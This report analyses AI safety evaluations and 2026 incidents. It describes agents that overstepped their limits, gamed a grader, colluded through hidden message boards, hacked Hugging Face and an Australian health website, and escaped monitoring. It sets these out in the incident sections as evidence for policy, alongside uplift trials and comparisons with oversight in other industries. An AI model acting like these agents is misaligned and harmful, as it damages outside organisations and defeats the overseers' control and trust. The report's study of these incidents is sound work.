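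AI made no statistically clear difference to most results, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. It helped novices most at the beginning, which may have encouraged them to keep going. Half of the people with AI were refused help at least once, so the trial measured the models' safeguards as well as their capabilities.

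RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and published it on 28 May. By then AISI had already reported that Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack without a person guiding each step. The trial was still good evidence about how people used the older models, but a government relying on it alone would have had a badly outdated picture of the danger.

Private money paid for the best-known trial in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists its funders as the Frontier Model Forum (set up by large AI companies), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial in Massachusetts. Staff from several AI companies helped design and run it, but the funders did not control it. The US government played a tiny part, through a public NIST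 random-number service that the statistician used to assign people to groups.

In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials and did not form a dangerous procedure. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

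Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the procedures. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and beginners could not easily recognise the mistakes. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

AI may have made a difference despite this null result. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required roughly 600 people, about four times as many as took part. The results are compatible with AI having cut the 6.6% success rate by three-quarters or raised it to about 17%.

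The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Its designers had expected AI to raise the success rate from about 19% to 40%. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and probably no more than 2.6 times. Risk assessors can use such estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect.

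The trial also showed why testers should not rely on written questions alone. AISI had found that models far outperformed people with doctorates on its biology questions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI also found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. But being able to write a plan doesn't mean a person can carry it out, especially if they have never kept cells alive in a dish.

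The result began to go out of date before the trial ended, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had achieved the highest score that the non-profit SecureBio had seen on a difficult test of practical virology. But the trial had shown that such scores are a poor guide to how beginners perform in the laboratory, so somebody would have to repeat it with Astra to find out whether a beginner using the model would succeed.

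Repeating the trial would not be very expensive for a government. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), which suggests that AI safety institutes could run such studies. That is nearly a fifth of the American centre's annual budget but about 2% of AISI's. METR adds that most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model with the same group of people is fairly simple. A public body that kept a laboratory and trained staff ready could therefore update the result much faster than a team that started again each time.

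### NIST's attempt to measure effects on users

In 2025 NIST tried out a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which is unrelated to the British research funder also called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, help people travel or discuss television programmes without revealing the plot.

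These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones, so NIST could let members of the public test the applications without endangering anyone. An application that gives away the ending of a series might also reveal private information, and one that ignores a nut allergy might ignore other personal needs. NIST still has to show that failures on the harmless tasks predict failures on the serious ones.

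NIST tested each application in three ways. It sent the application a fixed set of questions, asked people to try to make it break its rules, and asked others to use it as they normally would. Trained reviewers then read the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst.

| Example application | Fixed questions | Deliberate attempts to break the rules | Ordinary use | Overall score |
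|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST (2025) warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the results within each row also differ. The television guide did worst in ordinary use, so a developer who relied on the fixed questions would have thought it much safer than its users' experience suggested. The opposite was true of the meal planner, perhaps because the fixed questions combined several awkward demands, such as a nut allergy and a wish for food to be as raw as possible.

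Users and reviewers also scored risk differently. In ordinary use, users gave the television guide a risk score of 5.00, while reviewers gave it 3.58. For the meal planner, users gave a score of 2.03 and reviewers 3.56. Users may be satisfied with a meal plan because they haven't noticed its flaws. A programme that only asks users whether an application helped them would miss such problems, while one that only asks experts would miss some of what annoys or misleads users.

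Even trained reviewers found it hard to agree on what counted as a failure. In their initial judgements, they found a broken rule in 185 of the 630 cases (29%) where they gave a definite answer. In the calibrated judgements, the figure was 49 of 267 (18%). The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but the gap suggests that the measured rate of harm depends partly on how reviewers apply a definition. NIST plans to work on better ways to measure uncertainty, and in September 2026 it published a manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

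In the pilot, NIST asked the people who tried to break the rules whether they had seen harmful results outside the scenario and, if so, what they were. The example scores do not include the answers, although these could be the most useful part of the exercise for finding new problems. Any testing body could easily add the question to its own studies.

The pilot measured what people thought of an application and what they expected to do next, such as whether they would cook the recommended meal. It did not check afterwards whether the meal made them ill. Doing so would take longer and cost more, but it would come closer to measuring harm.

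### Which results the public sees

Published tests don't reliably show how many surprises the testers have found. Most results confirm, rule out or measure a known risk, as those of AISI's hacking tests, the persuasion study and the biology trial did. The July attack was different because AISI's staff noticed something they had not set out to test.

The subjects also reflect the institutes' priorities. AISI published 41 blog posts between February and October 2026. By a rough count, about a third were about hacking, and only about four were about everyday use, including flattery and productivity at work. The blog is not a complete record, since the persuasion study has no post of its own. But a reader who judged the dangers of AI from this list would probably give too much weight to hacking and too little to the risks for patients, pupils or people claiming benefits.

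The record is even harder to interpret because the public has seen only some of the American centre's evaluations. Suppose a testing body carries out 40 evaluations and four reveal something unexpected. If it publishes those four and another four that found nothing unusual, readers will see surprises in half of the published tests, although the true rate is 10%. If it withholds those four to protect national security or a company's interests, readers will see no surprises.

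Both kinds of selection probably occur. A dramatic finding attracts attention and helps a public body justify its budget, but a serious weakness may be too dangerous to publish before the company has fixed it. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger, so they can't estimate how often publicly backed testing uncovers unexpected harms.

A public register of evaluations would help. Testing bodies could list each one when it begins, with its general subject and date, and later add whether it found anything unexpected and whether the developer made a change. They could leave out the model's name and the details of any weakness. Medical researchers already register their trial plans in advance, as Hackenburg and colleagues and the biology trial's researchers did for their studies.

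## What the incidents of 2026 show about missed risks

AISI's accident in July was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents attacked real computers during a test. Two others involved models that OpenAI was using only internally or had stripped of their usual safeguards. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health website three months earlier.

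Incidents like these resemble medical case reports, which describe what happened to a single patient. A case report can show that a drug may cause a rash, but not how many patients will get one. Similarly, nobody can calculate how often such incidents happen without knowing how many comparable runs took place. The number of agents involved doesn't change this, because the agents at Hugging Face recruited one another and so were not independent cases.

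### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, each requiring a working attack on a piece of software through one particular flaw. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, tested with some of its safeguards switched off. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

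Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed traces of others in a shared store of software and began to leave messages there. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed.

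*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

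The agents' apparent motive was to get a good score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind, and the agents could have just handed in their answers. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by looking for solutions. The difference matters for test design because keeping the answers secret would not have removed the motive that METR found.

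OpenAI's technical report also gives the dates of several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network for openings | Staff traced the alert to the hacking test and decided not to stop it |
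| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared store, which they already controlled | Staff took the store offline, replaced it with a better-protected copy and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, then broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the break-in |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led staff to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | Staff connected the attacks, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

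Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The article also repeats OpenAI's statement that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's computers, but the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

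By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI stressed that the models had been running without the protections in customers' versions.

The break-in is best described as an unexpected combination of known abilities. OpenAI knew that the models could hack, because it was testing that ability. It had trained the research model to work with others, and it had studied cheating on tests for a decade. The surprise seems to have been that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack an outside company. Planned Obsolescence published Cotra's own post about the incident, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

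It is harder to judge how far OpenAI had foreseen the harm, because people there knew different things. When the tests restarted on 7 July, some staff had already seen agents using a message board and taking over a shared service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how significant this was. The break-in surprised them, though their colleagues had already seen most of what led to it. Better communication inside the company might have helped more than another test.

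There is no public evidence that any government had tested the research model. The American centre's agreement with OpenAI was about public releases, so it may not have covered a model that OpenAI never meant to release. It is also unclear whether officials had tested GPT-5.6 Sol for anything like this. The White House had asked OpenAI in June to limit that model's first release but has not published what its staff found.

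The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an electronic intelligence agency, issued a notice about the risks of such agents three days after OpenAI's disclosure. British MPs asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. President Trump had ordered the American framework for testing models' hacking ability in June, so it was not a response to the break-in.

### How independent the investigation was

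Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six, as OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They received the messages and the records of about 1,300 agents, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible even to its own staff.

They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, equal to 4% of the American testing centre's annual budget. They needed it because many of the records were millions of tokens long, too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that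 an agent's behaviour was malicious.

OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The two sides also agreed on seven questions, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough. A government deciding what to do next would probably want those three answers most.

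One reader, commenting on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse to invite the team again. The team partly concedes this in a footnote. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is probably reliable, since it rests on a large set of records and they describe its gaps openly. The restrictions mainly affected which questions they could ask.

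### The Australian health website

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. This was part of an internal evaluation of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister later gave to parliament. The agent, which lacked the safeguards of public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into the server behind a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read internal files on the server and left a small test file there.

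OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. It told Information Age that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

Nobody noticed the Australian incident when it happened. OpenAI found it 54 days later, on about 11 August, while searching the records of billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a public mailbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion,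 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

This harm was closer to a familiar one that went further than expected. OpenAI's later investigation showed that its agents had been getting around obstacles during training since at least May. In June an agent did the same to a government website. The published accounts describe one agent with an ordinary research question, not a large group with hacking tasks. This classification is tentative because the accounts don't reveal what OpenAI's staff had expected the agent to do when a website refused it access.

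The published accounts do not identify the model either, and there is no public sign that a government had tested it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models". She wanted tests to examine how agents reach their goals as well as whether they succeed. The Medicare agent might have received a perfect score on a test that measured only the accuracy of its spending figures.

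Public agencies investigated the incident, so OpenAI did not fund the review, whereas it had partly funded METR's work. The prime minister's department ran the review with several other agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Another was Services Australia, which had an interest in the result because it ran the website and was slow to read OpenAI's email. The government published the recommendations but not the findings. OpenAI had offered to supply evidence, but the public does not know whether the reviewers saw the agent's full record or could test the model. METR described the weaknesses of its own investigation, so outsiders can judge them much more easily than those of the Australian review.

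Although the intrusion was small, the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. It promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties and assigned the AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Two of the recommendations were to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported by a deadline, and to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its model.

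A parliamentary inquiry had already asked the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies and to require any company that trains models in Australia to give security agencies early access, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support compulsory incident reporting. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

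### Whether public testers would have caught the behaviour

One way to read these incidents is that public testers needed more computing and earlier access. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could work on a task for longer, and it let some work far longer than its customers can. Short runs would have shown less, as with AISI's hacking tests. AISI's accident in July also suggests that outsiders can provoke such behaviour, since one of the agents that went beyond their task used GPT-5.6 Sol.

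If one agent in 10,000 leaves a message for others, a tester again needs about 30,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing one. If each run uses one GPU for a day, those runs take 720,000 GPU hours, less than 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. A government could provide that much computing, though for a closed model it would have to ask the company to do so.

Even then it might learn very little about how agents behave in groups. A careful tester would run each agent on a separate machine, where no other agent could find the message. The tester would see one odd file and no attack. Stricter isolation makes the test safer but less like the conditions in which the agents organised themselves.

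The other reading is that pre-deployment testing was the wrong tool. Both incidents happened while OpenAI was using models internally, and it never planned to release the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A check just before release comes too late to prevent earlier harm, and a model that stays inside the company never gets one. Such a check can also make internal use look safer than it is. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked out-of-scope computers less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the software and instructions used in customers' versions. Someone who tested only that version would probably have missed the behaviour.

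On this reading, OpenAI needed to monitor its own agents continuously, and outsiders needed a right to see what it found. A single inspection of internal models would not have been enough. OpenAI and three other companies let METR assess the agents they used internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), but the first file that an agent is known to have left in OpenAI's shared store dates from 20 April, after that assessment.

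The second reading is more convincing for the Hugging Face attack. That attack depended on many agents sharing a service, and it mostly involved a model that public testers had no clear right to see. OpenAI's staff had also received several warnings without outside help. The first reading is more plausible for the Australian website. One agent faced one obstacle during an ordinary task, and a tester with the same model could have built an imitation website that refused some requests. But "earlier access" would have to mean access to internal models during training and research, which is much more than the voluntary agreements clearly provide.

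More testing can also cause incidents. On 29 July the private testing firm Irregular reported that it had accidentally left a simulated exercise connected to the internet. OpenAI reported that the target's made-up name matched a real website, and that a model attacked that site. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, created the label "accidental-cyberattacks" to track such cases. If governments paid for many more tests, they would also have to pay to contain those tests.

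### What evidence would separate the two readings

Repeating the test would provide the most direct evidence. OpenAI still has the research model in restricted storage. It could let public testers study the model in a sealed copy of the original environment, with the budget of a normal pre-release test and without being told what to look for. They could run agents alone and then in groups of ten, 100 and 1,000, with and without a shared service. If single agents regularly broke the rules, ordinary tests with more time and earlier access would have had a good chance of catching the problem. If only the large groups did, somebody would have had to observe the agents in OpenAI's normal research to catch it. The testers would have heard about the break-in, so the test could not be completely blind.

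Governments could also disclose whether they tested GPT-5.6 Sol before July and what they measured. If they gave it long tasks with an impossible goal and saw no problems, that would be evidence against relying on pre-deployment tests. But if they measured only its hacking ability, we would learn little from the incident about what a broader test could have found.

A third kind of evidence would come from many incidents instead of two. METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If companies also logged where each case began, people could count how many arose in training, in internal use and after release. Public incident databases cannot supply these counts because they depend heavily on press reports. Nolan (2026), in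 *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about another case, in which its agents had used an outside website as a message board.

### Hindsight and the incidents that never happened

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The alert of 27 June looks like an obvious warning now because everyone knows what happened two weeks later, but the person on call may have seen it among hundreds of others. If a company gets 500 alerts a month and one comes before a disaster, an investigator who studies only that one will think the staff were careless, even if nobody could have told it apart from the other 499.

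That excuses some of OpenAI's decisions more than others. On 5 July its staff found that agents had taken control of a shared service. The company fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. But the takeover was serious regardless of what happened next, and OpenAI did not need hindsight to see that it should find out why the agents had done it before restarting the tests.

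Hindsight also makes a proposed solution look better than it is. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the attack, so catching the same attack is an easy test. The claim also leaves out false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs, a million harmless runs would produce 1,000 false alarms. Ruling out each one in 30 minutes would take staff 500 hours, and they might start to dismiss alerts, as the person on call did in June.

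Successful prevention is much harder to see. Suppose ten models would each have caused a break-in, and testers catch eight of them. The public hears about two break-ins. It would also hear about two if only two models were dangerous and testers missed both, even though testing prevented 80% of the break-ins in the first case and none in the second.

OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July could have been one of these invisible successes, but the agents found another way out within two days. If they had not, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report, OpenAI would have had less reason to search its old records, and the Australian government might still not know that an agent had been inside its website.

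## What pollution audits, aviation and medicine show

Governments have been testing AI models with companies' help for only about three years. That is too short to learn whether testers stay honest when they depend on the companies they test, or whether sharing data helps detect harm early. Factories, airlines and drug makers have had similar arrangements for much longer, and economists have run a randomised experiment on one of these arrangements.

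### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a private audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures what comes out of the factory's chimneys and waste pipes, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, an auditor can't work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for filing a false report.

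But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, auditors often did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. About half of the factories carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

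1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the ordinary factories. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* points out that researchers can rarely check auditors' honesty so directly.

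The ordinary system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but by the engineers' readings only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but high enough to look believable. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

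The reform cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore can't explain the improvement.

Factories with the new audits also polluted less. Six months after the last audit, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11.

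Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

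People who want a central fund to pay AI evaluators can cite this experiment, but central payment was only one of four changes, and every factory in the reformed group got all four. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would get more work even if a central fund paid them. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when it began. But it began for all the auditors in the reformed group at once, so something else might have caused the jump.

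Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment is good evidence that a reform can make testers more truthful about a known harm. But because the auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, it is not evidence that honest auditors would discover a harmful pollutant that was not on the list.

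### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

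The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, tried to set up a safety reporting system in 1975. The system received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that people would not report to the agency that could punish them, and suggested that reports go to the space agency NASA instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA funds, opened in April 1976.

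Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send reports to NASA. In an example from FAA Safety Briefing (2010), a pilot taxiing in the dark overshot a faded line before a runway by about ten feet. The pilot may have broken a rule, and so needs a good reason to report it. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes identifying details before passing a report on. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA also treats filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" and can waive the penalty for a violation, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

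These protections seem to have worked. By 2012 the system had received a million reports and was getting more than 60,000 a year. Its director, Linda Connell, said in an interview that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality (NBAA 2012). NASA's analysts have more than 175,000 hours of flying experience between them. They don't need to decide in advance what to look for, so they may recognise a danger that nobody had asked about.

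One hazard that emerged this way was distraction in the cockpit. Connell credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids airline crews to chat or do unrelated tasks during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight. She was describing her own programme's success, so the rule might have had other causes. But her account is plausible, because an analyst reading many similar reports could see a pattern that a single crew that missed an instruction while chatting would not.

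As with AI incident reports, nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these numbers. According to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people often treat the reports as a valid statistical sample when they are not.

### Pooling the airlines' data

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines started a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which also uses machine-recorded data. Airlines already collected flight data from their aircraft and safety reports from their staff, but they couldn't easily compare themselves with the rest of the industry. According to Flight Safety Foundation, analysts can now search data from many airlines, stored on the companies' own servers and the government's, with identifying details removed. If one airline's aircraft often come in too fast at a certain airport, analysts can find out whether other airlines'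 aircraft do too.

In 2013 government auditors found that the FAA was still "years away" from using the airlines' confidential data to predict problems, and that its safety inspectors weren't allowed to see the data, according to The Washington Times (2013). Because of this confidentiality, the inspectors, who had the most direct power to correct an airline, could not use some of the best evidence about it. A later audit found progress, HSToday reports.

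The FAA's report to Congress on ASIAS (FAA, 2020) quotes a congressional committee that credited the programme with safety improvements. The committee said this in instructions to the agency, not in a study, and no study seems to isolate the programme's effect on accidents. Over the same decades, airlines also bought more reliable aircraft, installed better warning systems and changed how they trained crews, any of which could have made flying safer.

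Even with a good comparison, it would be hard to tell whether a data programme prevents crashes, because airline crashes are so rare. Suppose a country has one fatal crash a year on average, and a data programme halves the risk. Over ten years there would be about five crashes instead of ten. But even without the programme, there would be five or fewer about 7% of the time by chance. The case for both aviation programmes therefore rests on particular hazards they found and on the reasonable belief that fixing a hazard prevents some crashes, rather than on the accident rate.

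### Searching medical records for drug harms

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines based on trials that are often too small or too short to reveal rare side effects. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build what became Sentinel, a system for checking medicines after they go on sale, using data on at least 100 million patients.

Insurers and health systems keep their own records, much as the university did in the NAIRR project on student data. Each converts its data into a common format, so that a prescription or diagnosis looks the same everywhere. A coordinating centre led by Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute writes one program for each question and sends it to all of them. The insurers and health systems run the program and return summary results, which the centre combines for the FDA. By April 2024 the network covered nearly 129 million people who were enrolled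 and generating new data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

The system's full cost is not public. The FDA raised the pilot's $100 million spending limit to $135 million because the network grew faster than planned (Pink Sheet's *Mini-Sentinel Funding Raised To $135 Mil. To Support Larger-Than-Expected Data Resource* (2013)). In 2019 it signed a five-year contract worth up to $220 million (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *FDA commits up to $220 million for next phase of drug-safety monitoring* (2019)). Drug companies, whose fees cover part of the cost, have asked the FDA for total spending figures for each year from 2018 to 2025. The FDA replied that those figures reflect historical costs.

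If the FDA spent the whole 2019 contract evenly, it spent about $132 million from 2022 to 2024. It worked on 86 studies in that time, which comes to about $1.5 million each. Part of the contract paid for new methods and data that later studies will use, so an ordinary study probably cost less.

### How often Sentinel changed a decision

From 2022 to 2024, Sentinel's results informed four changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal. In 17 other studies, the FDA concluded, partly from Sentinel's results, that it didn't need to act. Sentinel therefore informed 22 decisions from 86 studies, or about one in four, if decisions not to act are counted, and only five if they are not.

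FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) reports 784 completed analyses, 12 label changes, four public safety warnings and one withdrawal since 2016. Those 17 actions amount to one for every 46 analyses, though a single study often needs several analyses. FDA's *Assessment in Support of the Sentinel System* (2022) reports more than 40 regulatory actions from 82 studies in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Since that is more than the 17 for the whole decade, the FDA must have included milder steps in the higher count.

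A decision not to act can be valuable too. In an early case, data from the pilot helped persuade the FDA not to change its advice on Pradaxa, a blood thinner, after reports of bleeding. A needless warning might have led patients to stop taking a drug that prevents strokes.

Sentinel can't answer many of the FDA's safety questions. Before the FDA can require a company to study a serious risk after approval, it has to decide whether Sentinel could study that risk instead. By the end of 2024, it had found Sentinel sufficient for 26 risks. From 2022 to 2024 alone, it found Sentinel insufficient for 134, many of them about pregnancy. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) attributes earlier findings of insufficiency mainly to insurance bills that often lack clinical detail and to billing codes that, for some illnesses, nobody had checked to see whether they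 identify the right patients.

Of the practices in these three industries, Sentinel's open-ended searches come closest to looking systematically for unexpected harm. The software, TreeScan, compares a very wide range of diagnoses among people taking a drug and flags any that are surprisingly common. By late 2025 the FDA had run such searches on eight products. Most of the alerts matched known side effects, such as nausea with the diabetes drug semaglutide. Two alerts seemed worth investigating, but the FDA closed both before a full evaluation, so these searches have not yet led to any reported change in how doctors use a drug. The eight products may have had no hidden dangers, or the software may have missed them. The three pilot searches also left out cancer and pregnancy, where a hidden harm might well appear.

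A doctor's observation has been more productive. The FDA's staff found a published report of one baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, one of the heart drugs called beta-blockers. They used Sentinel to find out how many children took such drugs and how often this happened. They combined the results with other case reports and poison-centre records, and the FDA then added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers. The pilot also helped link the blood-pressure drug olmesartan to intestinal problems, according to AMA, and the FDA issued a warning in 2013.

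### Where AI is different

| | Gujarat's factories | American airlines | American medicines | The most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the product changes | Slowly | Slowly, with the regulator's approval | Hardly at all | Every few months |
| Who knows how much people use it | Not needed, since auditors measure emissions directly | Airlines and the regulator | Insurers and public health programmes | Mainly the developers |
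| Measures of harm | A legal limit for each pollutant | Accidents and near misses | Diagnoses and deaths | Agreed for some harms only |
| Government's power | Can close a factory | Can ground aircraft and suspend licences | Can require studies and restrict sales | Mostly voluntary testing in the US and Britain |
| Number of companies | Hundreds | Dozens | Hundreds | A handful |

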